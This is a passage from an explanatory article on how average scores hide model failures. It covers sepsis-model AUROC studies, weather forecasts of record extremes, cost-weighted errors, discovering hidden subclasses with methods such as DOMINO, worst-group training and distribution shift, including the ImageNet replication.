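Version 2 does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

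These figures leave out some of the sickest patients on arrival. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, alerts at the study's threshold caught 60% of the remaining cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower that to 42%.

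The model's results at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, show how easy negatives raise an AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently during 198,494 encounters there. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, nearly always without sepsis, made up 68% of all encounters. About 52% of the patient pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC therefore consisted of an admitted emergency patient with sepsis and an emergency patient who went home without it. Only 15% consisted of two admitted emergency patients.

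With a different definition of sepsis, which US health authorities use for surveillance, the overall AUROC was 0.85. It was 0.69 for patients admitted from the emergency department, 0.67 for direct admissions and 0.60 for patients admitted after surgery. Those three groups contained 3,874 of the 3,881 sepsis cases, so nearly every patient with sepsis was in a group whose AUROC was well below the overall figure.

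The higher figure may still be relevant in an emergency department, where staff don't yet know who will go home and could use a score that separates those people from the rest. A doctor on a ward needs the narrower comparison. Dutta and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to the patients being more alike, since many already have abnormal readings, which would make them harder for any model to rank.

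They also tested again whether the model was only following the doctors. Removing scores made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under the definition the model was trained on. Removing scores made after the first order for a lactate test, another early sign of suspicion, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. But the positive predictive value averaged over all alert thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests the restriction changed the mix of patients as well as the timing, which makes the drop in AUROC hard to interpret.

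### One score per patient or one per prediction

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the AUROC in two ways from the same version 2 scores. Across 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, it was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

For the per-patient figure, Tuttle and colleagues took one score from each stay, the highest in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and the highest in the whole stay if not. For the per-prediction figure, they started two hours after admission and, for each hour of the stay, took every patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged these, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

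Suppose a patient sets off an alarm on Monday, looks normal on Tuesday, and sets off another alarm on Wednesday, shortly before developing sepsis. The per-patient method counts one success and discards Monday's alarm. It also gives patients without sepsis less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. And it uses hindsight to choose the eight-hour window, since nobody on the ward knows when sepsis will begin.

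The per-prediction method counts Monday's alarm, and it is closer to what staff experience. By this method, 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one, compared with about 6 when counting by patient. But the method leaves out sepsis that begins in the first two hours, counts an alarm ten hours before onset as false even if a doctor could have acted on it, and gives long stays more weight than short ones. It also compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so the model's higher scores for new arrivals, who are at greater risk, don't improve its result.

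The 0.62 is also lower than other per-prediction results for version 2. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Tufts used the standard model without tuning it to local patients. That and the hour-by-hour averaging may each explain some of the difference. The choice of unit matters, but a gap as wide as 0.86 to 0.62 may not be typical.

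Even the per-patient figure hides worse performance among older patients. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.75 for people over 69, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for the two younger age groups. People over 69 had more than half of the sepsis cases (550 of 1,049).

### Rare events in physics and weather

In science, the result researchers want often depends on events that are rare in the test data. Materials scientists use neural networks and similar models to predict the forces between atoms, because calculating them from quantum mechanics is slow. They usually judge a model by its average error over many arrangements of atoms. In a battery material, lithium atoms spend nearly all their time vibrating in place and occasionally hop to a neighbouring site, yet the hops determine how well the material conducts. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) warns that a model can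 have very low average error and still get the energy needed for a hop wrong. *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials from Ab Initio Molecular Dynamics* (2026) makes the same point about general-purpose models trained on many materials. The hopping rate depends exponentially on this energy, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the rate by a factor of nearly 50.

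*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a physics simulation from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land outside Antarctica in 2020, the networks had lower average errors than HRES for wind, and all except Pangu-Weather also did better on temperature at most forecast lengths. But in places and at times when heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month, set between 1979 and 2017, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The networks underestimated temperatures during record heat, and their errors grew as temperatures rose further above the old record.

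The overall score could hardly have revealed this, because fewer than one in a thousand of the temperatures in the test were heat records. The test covers 244,450 grid squares at two times a day, or about 179 million temperatures, and 162,751 of them were records. The usual measure is root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. If a model's error were 2 degrees on ordinary days and 4 degrees on record days, it would be 2.003 degrees overall.

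Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair to the networks. Training that minimises squared error teaches a network to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 35°C, the best forecast by that standard is 36°C. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which might be 40°C. On days that reach 40°C, the network's forecast looks poor and HRES's may look excellent. But a test that includes only those days leaves out the days when HRES forecast 40°C and was wrong, so even a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would do very well on it.

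Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They also compared the models using measures that count false alarms, and on cases selected using the forecasts instead of the outcomes. HRES still did better. These checks weaken the objection, but they still compare a forecast of the average with a single simulated future.

Wessel and colleagues avoided that mismatch by testing newer networks that produce many possible forecasts, which together give a probability for each outcome. They compared these networks with the European Centre's own set of 50 simulations on every land square in 2022, using thresholds fixed in advance. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the network WeatherNext2 had a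 Brier score 24% better than the simulations. The temperature was higher than in any of the 50 simulations in 39% to 45% of the actual records, depending on the forecast length, and higher than in any of WeatherNext2's forecasts in 9% to 17%.

The newer result covers only heat in a single year, so it does not address Zhang and colleagues' findings on cold and wind. It also depends on which temperature data are treated as correct. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, but agree on only 317,000 of them. When Wessel and colleagues used the other reconstruction, the networks lost much of their advantage, and on some measures the simulations did better. The networks again did better when tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Rare cases can therefore be hard to score even once they are identified,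 because their labels are often the least reliable.

The dispute also shows that scoring only the important cases can mislead testers. If they choose those cases by outcome, as in the test on record days and partly in the per-patient sepsis score, they favour models that raise too many alarms, or they leave some false alarms out of the count. It is safer to choose cases by something known beforehand, such as a patient's age or the place and season, and to count false alarms as well as misses.

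### Weighting errors by cost

Sometimes an average score is a fair way to compare models. If every error is equally serious, model A is better than model B because it makes 28 fewer errors in 10,000 scans. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that researchers outside medicine have paid less attention to odd errors partly because errors in their fields are "roughly equivalent in cost". Poor performance on some subclasses also matters little. The worn joints in MURA, for example, seldom need urgent treatment. Choosing an overall score in advance also helps prevent testers from searching through subclasses until they find a poor result. If they check 20 subclasses on which a model is equally good, about one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

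When errors differ in cost, the natural measure is the total cost,

$$\text{cost} = \sum_g n_g\,(1 - a_g)\,c_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases in subclass $g$ and $c_g$ is the cost of one error there. On the routine scans, A makes 98 errors and B makes 196. On the urgent ones, A makes 80 and B makes 10. If a routine error costs 1, the totals are as follows.

| Cost of an urgent error | Model A | Model B |
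|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 206 |
| 1.4 | 210 | 210 |
| 10 | 898 | 296 |
| 100 | 8,098 | 1,196 |

B is the better choice if an urgent error is more than 1.4 times as bad as a routine one. To use this result, a hospital only needs to decide whether an urgent error is clearly worse than a routine one, not exactly how much worse.

The same method can weigh misses against false alarms. Dutta and colleagues used a version called decision curve analysis, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of correct alerts. At one of their alert thresholds, the sepsis model flags about 212 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 24 have sepsis and 188 do not. If catching one case is worth 20 false alarms, the net benefit is $24 - 188/20$, equivalent to catching about 15 cases with no false alarms. If it is worth only 5, the net benefit is negative, and the hospital would do better with no alerts.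 The break-even point is just under 8 false alarms per case caught. Across all thresholds, Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only for users who can tolerate many false alarms.

People will disagree about how serious each kind of error is. A nurse who answers the alarms may give a false one more weight than a manager does, and a hospital with few intensive-care beds may weigh errors differently from one with many. If developers publish results for each subclass and each kind of error, users can apply their own weights. But nobody can apply a weight to a hidden subclass, however serious its errors are, because the test set does not show which errors belong to it.

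## Finding hidden subclasses and training for them

Engineers have to find a hidden subclass before they can score the model on it. They can ask experts to list and label the likely subclasses, look through the model's errors by eye, or have an algorithm sort the test cases into groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried all three methods on their X-rays.

### Expert lists and error review

The hip-fracture and worn-joint scores in the previous section came from expert labelling. Specialists need time to label every test case, but they don't have to label the much larger training set. A professional body can agree on a list of subclasses beforehand, so developers know what they will have to report. But the list contains only subclasses that somebody thought of, and it goes out of date when a new treatment changes what the images look like. Nobody can label every combination of age, sex, disease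 stage and equipment.

Homeyer and colleagues warn that details nobody recorded when collecting the images are hard or impossible to recover later. They also advise against letting groups overlap by accident. If one scanner handled most of the older patients' slides, a low score for older patients might be due to the scanner rather than the patients' age. They say the US Food and Drug Administration expects makers of pathology software to use test sets that allow separate scores by medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanning equipment.

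In an error review, a reviewer looks for what the misses and false alarms have in common. Reviewers found the chest drains this way. They don't have to predict the subclass, and they label only the groups that look suspicious. But they do have to notice the pattern. If the test has three cases of a rare subclass and the model misses all three, they may not stand out among a hundred other errors.

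People also see patterns that aren't there. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of photographs in which a network failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on photographs fitting it was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object. When the students saw a random selection of the network's errors, only 35% of their descriptions were correct. A radiologist reviewing X-rays has more expertise, but the result is a reason to check any pattern before acting on it.

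### Clustering a network's features

The layers before a network's last layer turn an image into a long list of numbers, called its features, from which the last layer calculates the class scores. Images that the network treats alike have similar features, so the images in a hidden subclass may form a separate cluster.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) argues that if a network has a much higher error rate on one subclass than on another in the same class, at least some of the first subclass's examples must lie elsewhere in feature space. The network's answer depends only on the features, so if both subclasses had exactly the same distribution of features, their error rates would be the same. The subclass with more errors need not form a distinct cluster, though.

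The simplest way to look for clumps is k-means clustering. It starts with $k$ centres, which are points placed among the features. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors there to sort. Engineers therefore have to run the search on images from outside the training set.

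Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the features of all the test images in one class into $k$ clusters, with $k$ set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each $k$, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of the four pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

This worked well for collapsed lungs. Chest drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. It failed on the bone X-rays in MURA. Metal implants made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and worn joints 12% and 8%, even though the network scored very differently on these two subclasses. K-means splits images by the largest differences in their features, which may have little to do with the errors. Sohoni and colleagues also found that it often missed small clusters, even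 well-separated ones.

A more elaborate clustering method revealed a subclass that nobody had specified beforehand. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The method separated these images from the rest, and in 70% of runs it also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUROC was 0.957 overall, but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that doctors had found hard enough to diagnose that they took a biopsy.

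### DOMINO

Later methods also use the network's errors to form the groups. The best known is DOMINO (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a three-step method designed for images and other data with no recorded subclasses.

First, DOMINO gets each image's features from a separate network, such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. CLIP gives an image and a sentence similar features if they have similar content.

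Second, DOMINO sorts the images into groups with a mixture model. Each group $S_j$ has its own bell-shaped cloud of features, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The algorithm adjusts all of these to make the observed data as probable as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the features of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, the groups depend only on what the images look like. The larger it is, the more each group consists of one kind of result, such as missed collapsed lungs.

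Third, DOMINO describes each group with a phrase. It subtracts the class's average features from the group's average features, then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 problems, each with a known group on which a model did badly. It found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For groups of photographs, its first-choice description was right in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly. When the model did badly because of a feature that often accompanied the label, as chest drains do, sorting cases by true label and prediction worked better than DOMINO's mixture model. DOMINO missed most of the known groups, so it can't show that a model has no weak ones, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it could give engineers a false sense of security.

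In a newer comparison, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) found similar results on four image sets with known problem groups. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of land birds appear against land and 95% of water birds against water, so networks tend to misclassify the exceptions. The paper measured what share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group belonged to the real one. For standard networks, the average share ranged across the image sets from 44% to 75% with DOMINO and from 5% to 20% with k-means. The share could be much lower across whole groups. On Waterbirds, only 5% of all the images in DOMINO's best-matching groups belonged to the real ones.

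Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 100% on the ten most typical members. It requires a network that first predicts named concepts, such as beak shape, and then predicts the class from them, so somebody has to supply the concept labels. It also sorts only the misclassified images, where the problem groups are already more common. But it can show what went wrong. On Waterbirds, it found a group of land birds that the network had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the network classified these land birds as water birds too. Most land birds on water were classified correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors.

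*HiBug2* (2025) notes that real error groups have no ground truth to compare discovered groups with. In the paper's experiments, correcting a model's errors on one group also improved its results on overlapping groups, which suggests that several discovered groups can share one underlying weakness.

### Discovered groups and recorded attributes

Hospitals usually check a model's performance by age, sex and whatever else they have on record. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared this with using an algorithm to discover subgroups. They tested one network that detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The X-ray data had 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and visible artefacts. They fitted a version of DOMINO, the discovery algorithm, on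 validation data, then used it to divide the test images into 15 groups.

Accuracy was around 90% on most of the discovered X-ray groups but below 60% on some. The recorded attributes did not reveal any group that low. In the skin-lesion test, the network was right on only 5% of the 738 lesions in one discovered group.

That last figure is less alarming than it looks. All but 17 of the 738 lesions were benign, so the network must have classified nearly all of them as malignant. DOMINO sorts images partly by the network's predictions, and Bissoto and colleagues weighted those predictions heavily on this dataset. Where cancer is rare, a group of lesions that a network classifies as malignant will be mostly false alarms, whatever the lesions look like. The groups also differed in lesion size and colour, so the sorting was not based on predictions alone.

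The comparison also favours discovery because Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average of its scores across all the recorded attributes, which pulls extreme scores toward the middle. Their test with artificial marks is stronger evidence. They added bright lines and a hospital tag to X-rays so that both tended to appear with the disease, but recorded only the lines. Scoring by the lines missed the much larger gap that the tag caused, while scoring by the discovered groups reproduced it.

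### Intersecting demographic groups

The low-scoring X-ray groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so a demographic audit would have missed them. The network may still have performed worse for some demographic groups. Bissoto and colleagues scored each attribute separately, so a problem confined to older women, for example, would be diluted in the scores for women and for older people.

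Suppose a face-analysis program makes errors on 1% of lighter-skinned men, 5% of lighter-skinned women, 5% of darker-skinned men and 30% of darker-skinned women, and the four groups are the same size. An audit by sex shows error rates of 3% for men and 17.5% for women. An audit by skin colour gives the same two figures, so neither audit shows the 30% error rate for darker-skinned women. If the four error rates were instead 2%, 18%, 18% and 2%, the audits would show 10% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people alike.

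The best-known audit of such combinations is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Johnson and colleagues report that the programs were significantly less accurate for women with darker skin. Campaigners used the results to change how developers assemble face datasets, and the audit contributed to public debate about regulating the technology. Researchers have since found similar gaps in models that classify medical images. Konforti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Daneshjou and colleagues in which leading models for skin disease did noticeably worse on darker skin, which was underrepresented in the training data.

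Splitting patients by several attributes at once quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five age bands, five ethnic groups and two kinds of scanner make 100 combinations, so a test of 5,000 patients has an average of 50 in each.

### The worst of many groups

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in every one of those 100 groups, each with exactly 50 patients. It will make five errors per group on average, but the worst group will typically have about 11, for an accuracy of 78%. Two or three groups will have ten or more errors, though the chance of this in any single group is only 2.5%. An engineer who reports the worst group as a discovery will have mistaken chance for a real weakness in the model.

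One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold by dividing the accepted risk of a false finding by the number of groups, so 5% becomes 0.05% for 100 groups. A group then needs at least 14 errors to be flagged. This rules out most chance findings but also many real problems. If the model's true accuracy in a group were only 75%, that group would reach 14 errors in only 36% of tests.

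A second held-out sample avoids much of this loss. The engineers use the first sample to choose a suspicious group, define that group exactly, and then score the model on new cases that fit the definition. If the first result was luck, the new score will average 90%. With only one group to test, ten errors in 50 new cases are statistically significant, and a group with a true accuracy of 75% will produce at least that many 84% of the time. If the engineers test five groups on the second sample, they have to correct for five tests instead of 100.

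New cases are easy to group by age or sex, but assigning them to discovered clusters requires a fixed rule. For this reason, both Eyuboglu and colleagues and Bissoto and colleagues fitted DOMINO on one dataset and used it to assign the cases in another. Sohoni and colleagues found that setting the number of clusters too high produced spurious ones, which made the worst-group score unstable and too pessimistic.

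New cases also show whether people have described a group correctly. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, the students wrote 180 descriptions, some based on random errors and others on groups from DOMINO or a similar method called PLANESPOT. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of them. The network did much worse on the described group for 73% of the DOMINO descriptions, 49% of the PLANESPOT descriptions and 35% of those based on random errors. Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The photographs came from the same pool that the algorithms had searched, so a separate sample would have been a stricter test.

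Groups that looked convincing were no more likely to be real. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. The algorithms tend to select errors, so they can pick out the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that a network gets wrong and leave out the many it gets right. The three students who saw each group wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

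### Training for the worst group

Once engineers know the groups, they can train a network to do well on all of them. Standard training minimises the average penalty, or loss, over all training examples, so a small group has little influence. Worst-group training minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss of model $f$ on one example. The usual method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), gives more weight to groups with higher losses as training goes on. Model B from the previous section, which did better on urgent scans, beats model A when each is judged by its worst group.

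This objective also protects against changes in how common the groups are. The overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, whatever the mix of groups in future cases. This protection holds only if the mix of cases within each group stays the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare groups in Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

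Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to work without these labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the features within each class, and then trains a second network with Group DRO, using the clusters as the groups. The results below are for Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity photographs, which the network sorts into blond and not blond) and the skin lesions that had needed a biopsy.

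| Test | Standard training: worst group | Standard training: overall | GEORGE: worst group | GEORGE: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (accuracy) | 63.3% | 97.3% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (accuracy) | 40.3% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.876 | 0.927 |

The worst group in CelebA was blond men, who made up only 6% of the blond faces. Group DRO, trained with true group labels, reached 89.3% accuracy on them, while GEORGE reached 53.7%. GEORGE did worse because its clusters separated blond men poorly, and the cluster that best matched them could be as little as 14% blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large general-purpose image network, GEORGE reached 87.3%, but the original features worked better on the other datasets.

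Even training with true group labels did not help on the skin lesions. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that a network classifies poorly because they are rare from groups it classifies poorly because they resemble another class. Giving a group more weight in training can help with the first kind, but not with the second if the images lack the information needed to tell the classes apart.

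### Recent gains and costs

Many newer methods leave most of the network unchanged. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features from standard training and refits only the last layer, on a small sample in which every group has equal weight. This works because standard training often produces features that would support a better classifier than the one the network learns.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this refit of the last layer on a small labelled sample with a new way of estimating groups during training. Its average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that had the same access to group labels. The earlier figures came from published papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain. In a controlled comparison, the new grouping method raised worst-group accuracy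 from 69.0% to 78.9% before the refit. After the refit, accuracy was 90.3% with the grouping method and 90.6% without it, so most of the improvement in that test came from the refit.

Researchers disagree about whether engineers can do without group labels. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, replace the last layer with many small classifiers and train them to rely on different features. They report that, without any group labels, this often beats earlier methods on nine datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses no group labels and reports results competitive with DFR. But in the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even methods designed to avoid group labels used them to choose the final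 model. All these researchers also needed group labels in the test set to measure worst-group accuracy, so a hospital without group labels could not check whether a method had worked there.

The loss in average accuracy varies widely. On CelebA, To and colleagues report 95.0% for standard training and 92.9% for Group DRO. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, they report 88.6% for standard training and 78.9% for DFR, or about 970 more errors in every 10,000 X-rays. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports similar results for Group DRO on CheXpert, with 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average. The groups end up only a few points apart, partly because the network has become less accurate on the groups it had handled better. A hospital would accept that trade only if errors in the worst group were much more serious than errors elsewhere.

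## When the data in use differ from the test data

Worst-group training protects a model against changes in how common the known groups are. Deployment can bring other changes, such as a new scanner, a new definition of a disease, or a kind of patient missing from the test set. Engineers call any difference between the test data and the data in use a distribution shift. They can correct a test score for some shifts without collecting new labels, but not for others.

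### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as an X-ray, and $y$ its correct label. There are two ways to split the probability of meeting a particular pair:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not:

$$p_{\text{use}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

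*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics, but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease at every hospital.

In a label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the cases within each label look the same as before:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y), \qquad p_{\text{use}}(x \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)$$

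A flu epidemic is an example, if flu becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as in other years. Assuming that inputs with a given label stay the same makes sense when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this assumption makes no sense in weather forecasting, where today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain.

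In a concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

Concept shift happens when a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, because some patients with unchanged records now count as cases. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists other causes in medicine, including different standards of care, closer follow-up and unmeasured biological factors. A change in the mix of patients can also cause concept shift if the input does not reveal it. If a new hospital has more smokers, the same shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be cancer there, but a model that receives only the image cannot allow for this.

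### Reweighting the test cases

Under a covariate shift, engineers can estimate accuracy in the new setting from the old test cases. A model's chance of being right on a given input is the same in both places, so only the frequency of each input needs correcting. They multiply each test result by a weight:

$$\text{accuracy in use} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{case } i \text{ correct}], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

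Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones. If 80% of the test patients are under 65, its test accuracy is 92%. To estimate its accuracy at a hospital where only 40% of patients are under 65, we can weight each younger test patient by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each older one by 0.6/0.2 = 3, which gives 86%. This estimate is correct only if the patients within each age group are otherwise alike in the test data and at the new hospital. If the older patients at the new hospital are sicker than those in the test data, weighting by age will not correct for the difference.

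For a label shift, the weight is the ratio of the label frequencies, $p_{\text{use}}(y)/p_{\text{test}}(y)$. In the first section's screening example, 5% of people had the disease, and the model flagged 80% of the sick and 6.3% of the healthy. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, each sick test case gets a weight of 10 and each healthy one 0.53, and accuracy falls from 93% to 87%. The clinic doesn't even need to know in advance how many of its patients are sick. If the model flags 43% of them, the sick share $\pi$ has to satisfy

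$$0.80\,\pi + 0.063\,(1-\pi) = 0.43$$

which gives a share of about one half.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. In the age example, 1,000 test patients have an effective sample size of 500. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been over 65, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be 55. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes this instability as a weakness of the standard method. If the test had included no patients over 65, weighting could not correct for their absence.

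Images are also hard to weight, because the weights depend on how likely each image is in both the test data and the data in use. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) explains that engineers would need the joint distribution of all the pixels, which is extremely hard even to approximate. In practice they have to weight by something simpler, such as age or scanner, and hope that it captures what changed.

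Reweighting by inputs can't correct a concept shift. Two hospitals could have the same mix of X-rays but different rules for what counts as disease. Every weight would then be 1, so the method would predict the same accuracy at both, although the model might do much worse at one. The correct weight would be $p_{\text{use}}(x,y)/p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, and estimating it requires labels from the new hospital. Weighting methods for general shifts therefore typically use a small labelled sample from the new setting, according to *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026).

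### Rebuilding ImageNet

Even a shift that researchers tried to avoid can change scores a lot. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mentioned in the first section, which they describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, matched the original keywords, and had two graduate students follow the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers looked at each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers chose the final 10,000 photographs so that the selection frequencies in each class matched those of the original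 test images.

Accuracy on the new tests fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Given the size of the new test, chance could explain only about one point of that drop. The ranking of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times its old accuracy, minus 72.7 points, so a 5-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 8 points on the new one.

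Recht and colleagues then built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had picked.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

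The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but average accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points between them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were sensitive to small differences in how people had picked the images, and that the new images were slightly harder than the originals.

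Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some photographs got a high frequency by luck. Most of the Flickr photographs were less clear than the ImageNet ones, which had already passed a similar selection. If seven out of ten workers picked a photograph, that result was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet one. Matching the measured frequencies left the new test with images that were less clear than those in the original.

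When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction relies on a statistical model of the workers' choices, but a simpler check supports it. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is a cause.

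Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, later attributed the drop to the scoring. They found that about 48% of the new images have more than one correct label, compared with 16% of the originals. For example, a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, but the usual scoring counts "keyboard" as an error if the official label is "desk". When they accepted any correct label, the drop was less than one point for 78 of 315 models, though still as large as 11 points for others.

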